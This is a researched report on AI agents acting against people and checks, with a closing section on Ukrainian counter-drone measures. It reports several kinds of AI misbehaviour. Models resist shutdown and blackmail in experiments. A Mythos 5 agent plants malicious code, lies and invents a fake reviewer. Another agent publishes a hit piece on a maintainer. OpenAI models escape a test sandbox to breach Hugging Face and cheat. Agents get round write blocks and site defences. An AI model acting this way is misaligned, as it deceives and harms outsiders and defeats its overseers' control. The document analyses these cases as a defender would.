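In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested models in a scenario without personal conflict. The models worked through simple problems on a computer that was going to shut down before they finished. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered with the shutdown despite an instruction to allow it, and in the worst setup a model did so 97% of the time. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused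 about which instruction took priority. When they stated plainly that the shutdown took priority over the task, the models they tested complied. Schlatter and colleagues still found some resistance under clear instructions, but the strong effect of wording suggests that much of the resistance came from a strong tendency to finish the task.

Critics doubt that such scenarios predict how AI systems will act. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AIs to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and used too few controls. Lynch and colleagues say that they left the models few options besides failure and harm, and that they knew of no such case in real use. In their experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 7% of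 those where it wrote that it was a test. This suggests that the model was not just playing along with an obvious story, although what a model writes is weak evidence of whether it has recognized a test.

Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, almost never resorted to blackmail in the blackmail test, but the model also often remarked that it was being tested. It may have become safer or better at recognizing a well-known experiment, and probably both. The percentages from 2025 aren't reliable estimates for the models that attack networks now.

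### A student and a maintainer refuse an agent's code

In two incidents in 2026, real people refused to let an AI agent change open-source software. Anyone may read such software and propose changes to it, and volunteers called maintainers look after it.

The first took place during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks, with open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

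One Mythos 5 agent found an internet domain in its test environment that matched the email address of a real programmer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), it wrongly concluded that infecting his projects would give it access to the system it had to break into. It proposed a change to one project, a network scanner, and hid malicious code in the change. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to, noticed the code and posted a warning.

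The agent replied that the change was harmless. It altered the code, claimed that the suspicious part was left over from private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to accept it. Then it created a second identity, posing as an ordinary user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Demir began to doubt himself, but ran the code in a sealed environment and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected it. Demir said the lies had made him think he was dealing with a person, according to a Reuters interview carried in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*.

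The agent tried to discredit Demir, whose warning was blocking the change. This looks like adaptation rather than retaliation, because undermining the warning served the task. Neither account describes the agent pursuing Demir as an end in itself after the maintainer had refused.

The conditions were unusual. In some runs AISI had mistakenly given the agents the instructions for a different challenge, which led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. This mistake doesn't fully explain their behavior, because some agents with the right instructions acted the same way. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders. Anthropic said, in a statement reported by Digi24's *Cum a prins un student un agent AI*, that the conditions did not represent any of its production models. The ten runs were also not independent, since one agent left accounts and messages that later agents found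 and used. The runs therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents turn on people who refuse them.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The February 2026 incident comes closer to retaliation. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, charting software downloaded about 130 million times a month. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, recounts that an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to matplotlib and Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published about him. It had searched his earlier contributions for signs of hypocrisy, and in the post it accused him of selfishness, prejudice and "gatekeeping".

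The post fits the definition of retaliation better than anything in AISI's account, because the agent went well beyond its task and singled out Shambaugh because he had refused it. The post did nothing to improve the code, though it may still have served the task, since it could have shamed Shambaugh into changing his mind. Shambaugh's own account, copied on Longterm Wiki, calls the case the first of its kind outside a laboratory.

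It is uncertain how much of this the agent did by itself. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched it between several models. He said that he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared, and he apologized. That denial is the most important part of his account, but nobody can check it, and he has an obvious reason to minimize his role. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* points out that people have often passed off their own activity as impressive behaviour by agents, for instance on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

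Even if the operator's account is true, he shaped what the agent did. In a follow-up post, *The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh published the agent's standing instructions, which told it not to back down when it was right and not to let people intimidate it. A model following such instructions could become hostile after a rejection without any motive of its own. A defender trying to predict retaliation might therefore learn more from the operator's instructions than from the name of the model, but a victim cannot see those instructions. At first, Shambaugh also had no operator to complain to. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent went on working for days while nobody claimed it.

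### Whether deceiving AIs makes honest offers harder to believe

Deceiving AIs may make peace through trade harder, even if they never retaliate, because such a peace requires AIs to believe that humans will keep their side of a bargain. Lukas Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs*, published by Redwood Research, argues that people may accidentally create AIs whose goals conflict with human goals, and could still make deals with them, for example by promising to help an AI that helps them. But humans control almost everything the AI sees, so it can hardly check whether an offer is real. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* adds that people routinely lie to AIs when testing them. An AI could reasonably mistake a genuine offer for another test.

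Fake offers could make real ones expensive. Suppose a developer stages 19 fake offers for every real one, the fakes pay nothing, and the AI cannot tell which offers are real. The AI should then value each offer at a twentieth of what it promises, so the developer would have to promise more than $20,000 to persuade the AI to give up something worth $1,000 to it.

Finnveden wants AI companies to publish a policy stating when they intend to be honest, so that an AI can tell a serious negotiation from an experiment. He doesn't ask them to stop all misleading tests. For several other uses of false information, *Being honest with AIs* suggests telling the AI that some of what it has seen is false without saying which parts. He thinks this uncertainty would preserve most of the benefit, and he wouldn't call the practice deception.

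The Leeds firm could similarly announce on its client portal that its network contains fake files. It would lose some surprise but perhaps not much protection, because agents that expected deception did less damage in Tracebit's earlier test.

A published policy may still not be enough when a lot is at stake. One reply to *Being honest with AIs* on the forum LessWrong compares the problem to lending a friend a million dollars on good faith, where most people would want an enforceable contract. A company that makes its promises publicly at least risks its reputation if it breaks them. But no company could fully compensate an AI for giving up, say, an 80% chance of taking over the world, so any promise of compensation would need a limit. Salib and Goldstein's proposal has the same difficulty, because small bargains are easy to make believable but preventing a catastrophe would take large ones.

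Whether an agent believes an order to stop matters only when the person giving the order cannot shut the agent down. The Toronto company can cancel its agent's keys and end the program, so it does not need the agent to believe anything. The Leeds firm has no such control, but its orders already carry little weight because developers train models to distrust instructions that arrive in outside text, and one more decoy would hardly change that.

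A more serious possibility is that agents will doubt whether the people asking them to stop exist. AISI could not determine whether its agent understood that Demir was real. The agent's written reasoning seemed to recognize the real world at some points and to assume a test at others, as SC Media notes. Developers routinely test models on invented companies and people, so a model might learn to treat a real person's objection as part of an exercise. AISI has not shown that this happened. If it did, the harm came mainly from developers' own tests, and a small firm's fake client list would add little to it unless many such tricks ended up in the text used to train later models.

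## Cases of AI agents deceived, studied and shut out on the open internet

Defenders on the open internet do not know in advance which visitors are AI agents, who runs them or what they are trying to do, so the evidence from real use comes from a handful of cases in which a victim, a security company or a group of volunteers kept good records. The best documented case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

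### The Hugging Face breach

The agents got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that users upload, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this one made a processing machine run the attacker's code. The agents then collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal clusters (groups of linked servers) over a weekend. Elastic, a security software company that pieced together the public accounts, dates the intrusion to roughly July 9–13. Akamai, another security vendor, says it lasted two and a half days, perhaps because Akamai leaves out the earliest steps. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, an average of about five a minute over two and a half days.

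Hugging Face already used a language model to pick out real warnings from its security records, and that system linked several signals that together pointed to a break-in. Staff then closed the two flaws in dataset processing, removed the attacker's access and rebuilt the compromised machines. They revoked and replaced the affected keys, and began replacing others as a precaution. They also changed the alerts so that a serious warning reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed their response.

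All of this happened on Hugging Face's own equipment, and it worked even though the company did not know who the attacker was. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, it reported that the attacker had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had found no sign of tampering with public models.

Hugging Face staff wanted AI models to read the whole log of the attack to work out what the agents had done. They first tried leading models that vendors host as a paid service, but the vendors' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Tracebit had planted text to make attackers' models refuse, and here the attacker's ordinary commands led to refusals for the defender. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights are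 public, and ran it on its own servers. The company finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it. This is sensible for a company with its own AI servers, but the bookkeeping firm in Leeds would probably have to hire someone who has them.

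Fast analysis can also be wrong. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes a later investigation in which Redwood Research and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read about 1,300 very long transcripts from the incident. The model repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and was overconfident. Hugging Face has not published a comparable error rate for GLM-5.2, so the company's timeline is better evidence of what the agents did than of how reliable AI investigators are.

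### What a hack-back would have hit

On July 16, Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the attack. It wrongly suggested that it was either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its rules or a public model with no restrictions. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse. According to Elastic, the models found an unknown flaw in OpenAI's test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get information that would help them cheat on the test. The only customer content they opened was solutions to such hacking problems, in five datasets.

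If Hugging Face had decided on July 14 to hack back, its logs would have led it to machines and accounts belonging to third parties rather than OpenAI. After leaving OpenAI's network, the agents had taken full control of a third party's server, a sandbox for running code, and launched the intrusion from there. They passed commands and stolen data through ordinary public services, such as sites where anyone can paste text, switching often between them. They also left data in datasets on Hugging Face and sometimes routed traffic through programs hosted on its platform.

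A counterattack on the launch server would therefore have damaged another victim. An attack on the public services would have disrupted their other users, and the agents already moved often. Hugging Face could remove the datasets and programs on its own platform without hacking anyone. An active defense like Mantis's would most likely have opened a connection to the stranger's server or to one of the many short-lived sandboxes the agents used.

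The intrusion was also over by July 14, so a hack-back could not have stopped it. A hack-back could still have produced evidence, but the owner of the launch server might have handed over the same records if asked. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and hired outside investigators, and OpenAI came forward within a week.

Elastic lists signs that the intruder was an agent, including searches in the logs that contained terms from hacking benchmarks. An investigator could have inferred from these terms that somebody was running a test, but not which company was running it. A criminal could also include such terms on purpose.

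Even with good attribution, Hugging Face could have counted only the actions taken against it, because counting the agents required OpenAI's records. Redwood Research and METR estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. MINT Research notes that the investigators made some of their main findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data.

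### Closing the attacker's account

In 2025 Anthropic cut off an espionage campaign in which its models, with little human involvement, attacked technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organizations. An investigator in this position has to choose between banning an account at once, which warns the operator, and watching it longer, which lets the attack continue.

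Closing an account also does little if the attacker can use another model. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a campaign that the security group Unit 42 could study unusually closely because the agent had put its working files on a server anyone could open. The operator had set up tools from Anthropic and OpenAI but ran the attacks on DeepSeek. OpenAI's safeguards blocked the requests that broke its rules, and the company eventually disabled a linked account. Unit 42 thinks the Western vendors' controls probably limited how useful their models were for the attacks.

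### A decoy in the place of the model

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that imitated an AI model carelessly left open to the internet, whereas most decoys imitate something an attacker wants to steal from. Criminals search for such exposed models because they can run their own agents on them while the owner pays the bill, a practice called LLMjacking.

This kind of decoy works because whoever supplies an agent's model can read the instructions that the agent's harness sends to it. An attacking agent called Skynet mistook the decoy for a usable model and sent it all of its instructions. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that these covered more than 70 hacking tools and allowed the agent to work for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. They also included several layers of text meant to get past a model's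 safety training, for example by presenting password theft as routine programming.

The instructions show that Skynet's operators wanted money, mainly from installing software that mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines, and they also stole databases and credentials. They expected the hijacked models to refuse requests. They had given the agent tools for finding more leaked keys and open models, so that it could use each break-in to carry out the next. Such an agent is hard to stop by closing accounts, because it keeps looking for new ones and none of them belong to its operators.

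The decoy did not reveal who the operators were. Symantec counted more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but that total includes every outside request that reached the decoy, and many came from programs looking for open models or trying out stolen keys. Symantec did not report how many attackers were responsible or how many victims Skynet had compromised. The figure of 100,000 steps is a limit in the instructions, and nobody has shown that the agent ever ran that long.

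Another agent gave itself away in the same way as Skynet. In March 2026, Zenity Labs recorded a single address sending an exposed AI server the full instructions for Strix, a well-known security-testing agent, and aiming it at a live website belonging to somebody else. The prompt, about 140,000 characters long, ordered the agent never to include the name Strix in anything it sent to a target. This may well have hidden the name from the website's owner, but the server supplying the model still received it in the prompt.

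An agent acts on whatever its model returns, so the owner of a decoy model could not only record what a visiting agent sends but also tell it to stop, or to run a command on the machine it came from. But the visitor may be innocent. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reproduces a report about a decoy that somebody had added to a service offering "free" AI models. A real programmer's coding agent connected to it and sent its session history, folder contents and a list of the tools it could use. The decoy gave the agent no commands, but if it had been set to take over its visitors, its owner would have broken into the computer of someone looking for a free model.

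### The swarmchasers and the agents on Tencent's servers

In September 2026, researchers reported that thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, had been using an almost abandoned German-language wiki as a message board. OpenAI had blocked the agents from writing to the internet, but they found a way to post by using their permission to read it. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* counts about 18,000 posts in which they shared answers to a timed research task and ways around their restrictions. Within hours of the news, volunteers were searching for other sites where agents were posting. One volunteer, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the published posts to his own AI agent and had it look for the odd names and phrases that the agents reused. The volunteers gathered on a chat server called Swarmchasers, and by September 10 they believed they had found agents on at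 least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds consisted of only a few posts, and much of the evidence had no independent confirmation.

The researchers' best-known case began on September 28. Agents running on servers in Hong Kong were trying to get information, such as which gate most visitors to Chengdu Zoo use, from Amap, a Chinese navigation service owned by Alibaba. Amap blocked them, so they used urlquery.net, a public security scanner, to open the pages. The scanner publishes a record of every page it opens, which is how the researchers found the agents.

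The agents' programs sent their results to temporary public inboxes, and the inbox service shows the address of the computer that created each one. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports that the researchers at first traced 15 of the 16 they could read to Tencent Cloud, the cloud service of the Chinese technology company Tencent. One request reached an inbox a second after the inbox was created and 35 seconds before its address appeared anywhere public, so only the system that created the inbox could have sent the request.

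This was strong evidence about the machines but much weaker evidence about who was using them. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) notes that anyone can rent space in Tencent's cloud. The requests had also passed through an intermediate server whose name seemed to refer to Tencent's Hunyuan models, but the operator of such a server chooses its name.

On October 4 the swarmchasers published a preliminary report. They then noticed agents using the word "fleet", the researchers' own term for them, and concluded that the agents had read the report. To lure them, the researchers added text that programs would see but people would not, inviting agents to send questions to an inbox. Part of the text was untrue. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports that it claimed the service had already helped other agents get information and would connect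 them to an assistant able to control a computer.

Rowan Howard-Jones, the researcher who set up the inbox, found about ten messages in it the next day. Fat Tail Daily, an Australian investor newsletter, puts the final total at 33 and quotes the researchers as later saying, "In hindsight it was not a good idea to be misleading". They had not expected the trick to work. The trick is a small example of the false offers that could make AIs doubt real ones. The researchers could probably have got replies by offering only to answer questions, since that part of the offer was true.

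The agents were polite, and one thanked the researchers after comparing six labels on a map with its own results. Some described their task, while others refused to give details of the system they ran on. A New York Times reporter also sent questions through the researchers. According to the Spanish version of his account, Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026), one agent replied that it was a single assistant answering a user's question and had no part in any coordinated action. This fits the researchers' finding that many agents were doing similar tasks in parallel without communicating.

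The same agent claimed to be Anthropic's Claude, which was probably false. The researchers compared the agents' writing with Claude's and found it a poor match. Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026) reports that when they asked Hy3, one of Tencent's own models, what it was, it answered "Claude" in 29 of 36 attempts. A model may say this because its instructions give it that name or because its developers trained it on Claude's writing. But the agents' answers about which services they had tried to use matched the researchers' records. Investigators can therefore learn something by questioning an agent, but they should check every answer against a log and give little weight to what it claims to be.

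Tencent acknowledged the activity on October 16. According to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, the company said it had been using the agents to evaluate other developers' models and that the activity did not come from Hunyuan. If this is right, the researchers had identified the right company, but the name of the intermediate server pointed to the wrong models. Nobody outside Tencent can check whether Hunyuan was involved, and the company has an obvious interest in attributing the misbehaviour to other developers' models.

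The deception did not stop the agents. Their messages ended around October 8, and a person close to Tencent told the Times that the experiment had finished. The swarmchasers gained information, but they also changed what they were studying, since agents that have read a report about themselves may behave differently afterward.

### Blocked requests and decoy pages

In the Amap case, the website refused to serve the agents. The swarmchasers recorded 2,818 attempts to get information, most of which failed. According to TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'*, nearly half of an earlier set of 2,372 records ended at an empty map page or a login request, and almost a quarter ended at a blank tab. The researchers found no evidence that the agents had broken through Amap's main defenses.

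But the agents kept trying after Amap blocked them. They sent requests through a translation service and other outside websites, tried to forge the tokens that Amap uses to recognize a normal browser, and contacted servers that Alibaba uses for testing. They also found a working access key in another company's public code. Amap returned real data, and the researchers could not tell whose account paid for it. The escalation was mild, and the agents were only trying to find information about a zoo gate, but it involved several companies that had nothing to do with the dispute.

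Some website owners try to avoid this reaction by letting the visitor in and wasting its time. Their usual targets are crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and copy what they find, often to train AI models. In March 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, introduced AI Labyrinth. When Cloudflare suspects that a crawler is copying a site against its owner's wishes, it adds links that people cannot see. These lead to AI-generated pages of true but irrelevant facts, which link to more such pages. A person would hardly ever go several pages deep, so the tool also helps Cloudflare recognize crawlers and block them elsewhere.

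A block immediately signals that a crawler needs another route, whereas a crawler in the maze keeps receiving pages, with no obvious sign that it should change its methods. It is unclear how much effort the maze wastes, because Cloudflare gave no measurement when it introduced the tool. The effect must depend on how the crawler is set up. If it copies at most 1,000 pages from each site and 700 of them come from the maze, its owner gets only 300 real pages. If it has no limit, it may eventually copy the whole site along with many maze pages, which the owner then has to filter out.

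The agents on Tencent's servers would probably have been poor targets for such a maze. Each was trying to answer one question about one place and had no reason to follow links about something else. A false answer would have deceived them more effectively, but Amap would have risked also showing it to real visitors.

### The agents that nobody counts

All these cases came to light because the agents left traces where outsiders could find them. Skynet sent its instructions to a decoy, the agents on the wiki wrote on public pages, and the agent that Unit 42 studied made its own files public. A more careful operator would avoid these mistakes, and its agents would be missing from the record. The known cases may therefore make agents look clumsier and easier to catch than they generally are.

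A public decoy run by Palisade Research shows how hard it is to count AI agents accurately. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a fake server that contained planted instructions and measured how quickly visitors responded. Ordinary hacking scripts ignore such instructions, and a person who followed them would usually take longer than a model. In about three months, the server recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and detected eight potential AI agents. Palisade Research had recorded about 16.6 million interactions by June 2026.

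Eight suspected agents in eight million attempts does not give the share of attackers who used AI, because a single script can make thousands of attempts and some of the eight may not have been agents. The first trial also ended in January 2025, before most of the models in this section existed. Above all, the decoy could only recognize agents that reacted to its tests. The true number would be 16 if it detected half of the agents that visited, and 160 if it detected one in twenty. Researchers can measure the detection rate in a laboratory, where they know which visitors are agents, but the agents that criminals use may be better at ignoring planted text.

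Two different kinds of decoy could give a better estimate, using a method biologists use to count fish. They mark the fish they catch, release them and see how many turn up in a second catch. If one decoy caught 20 agents, another caught 15 and 5 were in both groups, the estimate would be 20 × 15 ÷ 5, or 60. This works only if agents caught by one decoy are no more likely than other agents to be caught by the other decoy. Careless agents would probably fall for both, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

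People and agents are also easy to mistake for each other. The student Demir took a Mythos 5 agent for a human. One of the first 16 inboxes that the swarmchasers examined came from Iraq and seemed to belong to a person. Elastic suggests that an intruder may be an agent if it repeats steps that have already succeeded or follows a skilful move with a pointless command. But it recommends these signs only as supporting evidence, and they will become less useful as agents make fewer mistakes.

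These cases also don't measure what a decoy prevented, because nobody could rerun the events without the decoy. Symantec cannot know what Skynet would have done that day if it had found a real model instead. The swarmchasers have no way to count the agents that read their invitation and ignored it.

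## Jamming, misleading, taking over and shooting down drones

Ukraine's armed forces regularly publish how many drones Russia launches and how many they stop, so there is far more evidence on stopping drones than on stopping AI agents. Most of these drones are only partly autonomous. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone near the front by radio, watching its camera feed through goggles. A Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia also builds under the name Geran, can fly hundreds of kilometres to a target someone chose before launch.

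### How each countermeasure works

Jamming overwhelms a radio signal with noise. A defender can jam the control link, so the pilot's commands don't reach the drone, or satellite navigation, so the drone can't calculate its position from satellite signals. Those signals are easy to overpower because they start out about as strong as a couple of light bulbs and travel more than 20,000 kilometres to reach the ground (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). A drone can still estimate its position from its own motion sensors, but small errors accumulate. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), these estimates are usable for only seconds or minutes, depending on sensor quality.

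Spoofing deceives a drone with false satellite signals, so that it calculates the wrong position and flies off course. Software can easily detect that a signal has vanished and switch to a fallback, but a convincing false signal gives it no obvious reason to switch. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) compares several ways to detect spoofing and finds a weakness in each. For example, a spoofer can easily get round a simple alarm for abnormal readings, and checking a drone against its expected path works only if the path is predictable.

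In a protocol takeover, the defender sends commands in the format that the drone accepts from its pilot. If the drone cannot distinguish these from the pilot's commands, the defender can order it to land or turn away. This kind of soft hacking can let the defender capture the drone intact. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, Molloy mentions attackers hijacking a drone's software to read its data and find the base it came from. Anyone with a receiver on the right channel used to be able to watch a drone's video and work out its target, but digital links that hop between channels have largely ended this. Ukraine's public totals do not list takeovers separately, so they cannot be used to estimate how often takeovers succeed.

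A communications company can also cut off a drone without transmitting anything, much as an AI vendor can suspend an attacker's account. On February 1, 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, judged that the block was already weakening Russia's long-range attacks on Ukrainian supply routes, but that Russia was looking for other ways to control its drones.

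Defenders destroy drones with guns, missiles, nets or other drones. Pilots steer most interceptor drones straight into the target, although some fire projectiles or launch nets. The pilots depend on radar because they can hardly find a distant target in darkness or fog. There is much less evidence from this war about directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and high-power microwaves. *Drone Saturation*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists lasers among emerging approaches. In 2026 the Ukrainian General Staff told The Kyiv Independent that its defenses against jet-powered drones included fighter jets, anti-aircraft guns, interceptor drones and mobile teams with machine guns and shoulder-fired missiles (*Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*). It did not mention lasers.

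### What Ukraine's interception figures measure

Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 54,538 launches of Shaheds and similar drones in 2025 and 7,263 hits. The share that hit rose from 3% in January to 19% in October. Anokhin attributes the rise mainly to the constant large numbers of drones, which exhausted Ukraine's defenses. Russia had also fitted drones with antennas that resist jamming, and with cameras and modems that let a pilot steer around defenders.

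Anokhin's monthly counts of hits and interceptions always add up exactly to the number of launches. No drones are counted as having crashed or missed, so a "hit" seems to mean any drone that Ukraine did not report stopping. The number of such drones can differ from the number of actual hits. On one night in early November 2026, Ukraine failed to stop 39 of 193 drones and recorded strikes at 26 locations.

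Decoys also make interception rates harder to interpret. About 40% of the drones Russia launched in the last quarter of 2025 were cheap imitations meant mainly to draw fire. Shooting one down raises the interception rate but is also what the attacker wants. Assuming decoys caused none of the hits, 32% of attack drones got through in October 2025.

Ukraine's interception rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 89.9% in March 2026, according to defence ministry figures in Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026), which adds the caution "if the numbers are accurate". Russia then increasingly used jet-powered drones. In October, Ukraine stopped 4,859 of 6,473 attack drones, or 75%, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). The General Staff put the rate at 89% for conventional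 Shaheds and 66% for jets, which implies that about six in ten of the drones were jets. The overall rate therefore fell mainly because Russia sent more jets. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports a better week in late November, although that count includes decoys.

Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) reports that in one week near the front, Ukraine stopped 7,225 of 7,947 Lancets and Molniyas, which are short-range attack drones. The General Staff did not say how Ukraine stopped them.

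| Period | What Ukraine faced | Share stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Shahed-type drones and decoys | 97% | Anokhin |
| October 2025 | Shahed-type drones and decoys | 81% | Anokhin |
| March 2026 | Drones and missiles | 90% | Defence ministry, in Euromaidan Press |
| October 2026 | Conventional Shaheds | 89% | General Staff, in UA.News |
| October 2026 | Jet-powered Shaheds | 66% | General Staff, in UA.News |
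| November 22–28, 2026 | Conventional Shaheds and decoys | 91% | General Staff, in UA.News |
| November 22–28, 2026 | Jet-powered Shaheds | 77% | General Staff, in UA.News |
| October 29–November 4, 2026 | Lancets and Molniyas | 91% | General Staff, in Libertad Digital |

The 2026 figures all come from one side of the war, which wants to reassure its public. Reported damage provides a partial check, and CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* finds that it increased sharply in Ukraine between 2023 and early 2026. The interception rate could still have been high, because Russia was launching far more weapons. Between January 2025 and March 2026, the share stopped fell only from 97% to 90%, but the number that got through rose from 90 drones to about 660 drones and missiles.

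The totals are even less informative about which countermeasure works best, because "stopped" covers both destruction and jamming. In late 2024, Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* reported that almost half of Russia's drones were lost to electronic warfare, mostly jamming and spoofing. By February 2026, interceptor drones accounted for 30% of the aerial targets that Ukraine destroyed, according to a Ukrainian air force commander quoted in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026). The two figures have different denominators, so they do not show that interceptors overtook jamming, but a shift toward interceptors would fit Anokhin's account of better Russian antennas.

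Counts of drones shot down can mislead because they may cover different kinds of drone. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine says it shot down 33,000 Russian drones in March* (2026) gives the defence minister's figure for drones downed by interceptors alone. That is more than five times the ministry's total for drones and missiles stopped in mass attacks that month, presumably because it includes the many small drones flown over the front.

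### What an interception costs

*Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026) reports that when Russian decoy drones entered Polish airspace in the autumn of 2025, the defenders used missiles costing $1.2 million each. Ukraine could not afford to fire such missiles every night. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, says an interceptor drone costs $3,000 to $5,000 and quotes President Zelenskyy's figure of a 68% average success rate. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says interceptor drones succeed in over 60% of missions.

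If each mission uses up one interceptor, stopping one drone costs between about $4,400 (for $3,000 interceptors and a 68% success rate) and about $8,300 (for $5,000 interceptors and a 60% success rate), excluding radar and crews. A Shahed costs about $35,000 according to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*, and sometimes more than $100,000 according to UNITED24 Media, so the defender spends less than the attacker on either estimate.

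The cost advantage can disappear near the front, where a basic Molniya drone cost about $1,500 in May 2026. Stopping one with an interceptor may cost several times that, but it can still be worth doing because the drone might otherwise destroy an artillery piece or kill its crew.

Interceptors also have to be fast enough to catch their targets. According to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026), Ukrainian crews told the BBC that some Shaheds had become too fast for them. Ukraine has sent F-16s and other fighter jets after the faster drones while it tests new interceptors, which loses much of the money that interceptors save.

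### From radio to cable to onboard guidance

When jamming became common at the front, pilots first moved to other radio channels. Defenders then needed more jammers to cover all the channels, and Molloy's interviewees said they never had enough. In March 2024, Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov documented Russian attack drones that trailed a thin fiber-optic cable back to the pilot. Ukrainian forces had their own version a week later. Jamming has no effect on the cable because the commands travel through it as light.

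One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built a fiber drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. Fiber drones came into wide use later, after jamming probably made them worth the expense and cheaper cable from China made them affordable. By January 2026, they typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres, and some reportedly flew much farther later that year.

The cable's spool reduces the weight of explosives a drone can carry, and the cable catches on trees, so pilots have to fly slowly in wooded areas. Ukrainian soldiers in the Kursk region shot some of these drones down with shotguns. A passing drone can also cut the cable, so most systems that Euromaidan Press (2025) describes carry a backup radio.

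Onboard guidance is another way to resist jamming. Sweijs and colleagues describe software that navigates by camera, so the drone needs neither a radio link nor satellites. Other software takes over for the last part of an attack. The pilot picks a target on the screen, and the drone follows that patch of the image and steers into the target, even if jamming breaks the link. Nobody has to approve the final movements.

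### Whether countermeasures drive autonomy

Sweijs and colleagues call the jamming of the radio spectrum "the primary driver" for developing AI-enabled drones. Molloy likewise finds that jamming and spoofing drove work on fiber-optic control, new navigation methods and assisted targeting. Both studies rely mainly on interviews. Sweijs and colleagues met 28 people in Kyiv but did not observe the front or see classified data. But those people were close to the developers, and the explanation makes sense, because jamming a drone's link doesn't stop it if it can fly without one.

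Besides autonomy, jamming also led to the use of fiber-optic cables and mesh radios, which pass a signal from one device to the next. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* describes Russia's use of both, and both keep a human pilot in control. Shaheds have in some ways become less autonomous. They could once only follow a preset route, but now they often carry a camera and modem so that a pilot can change their course in flight.

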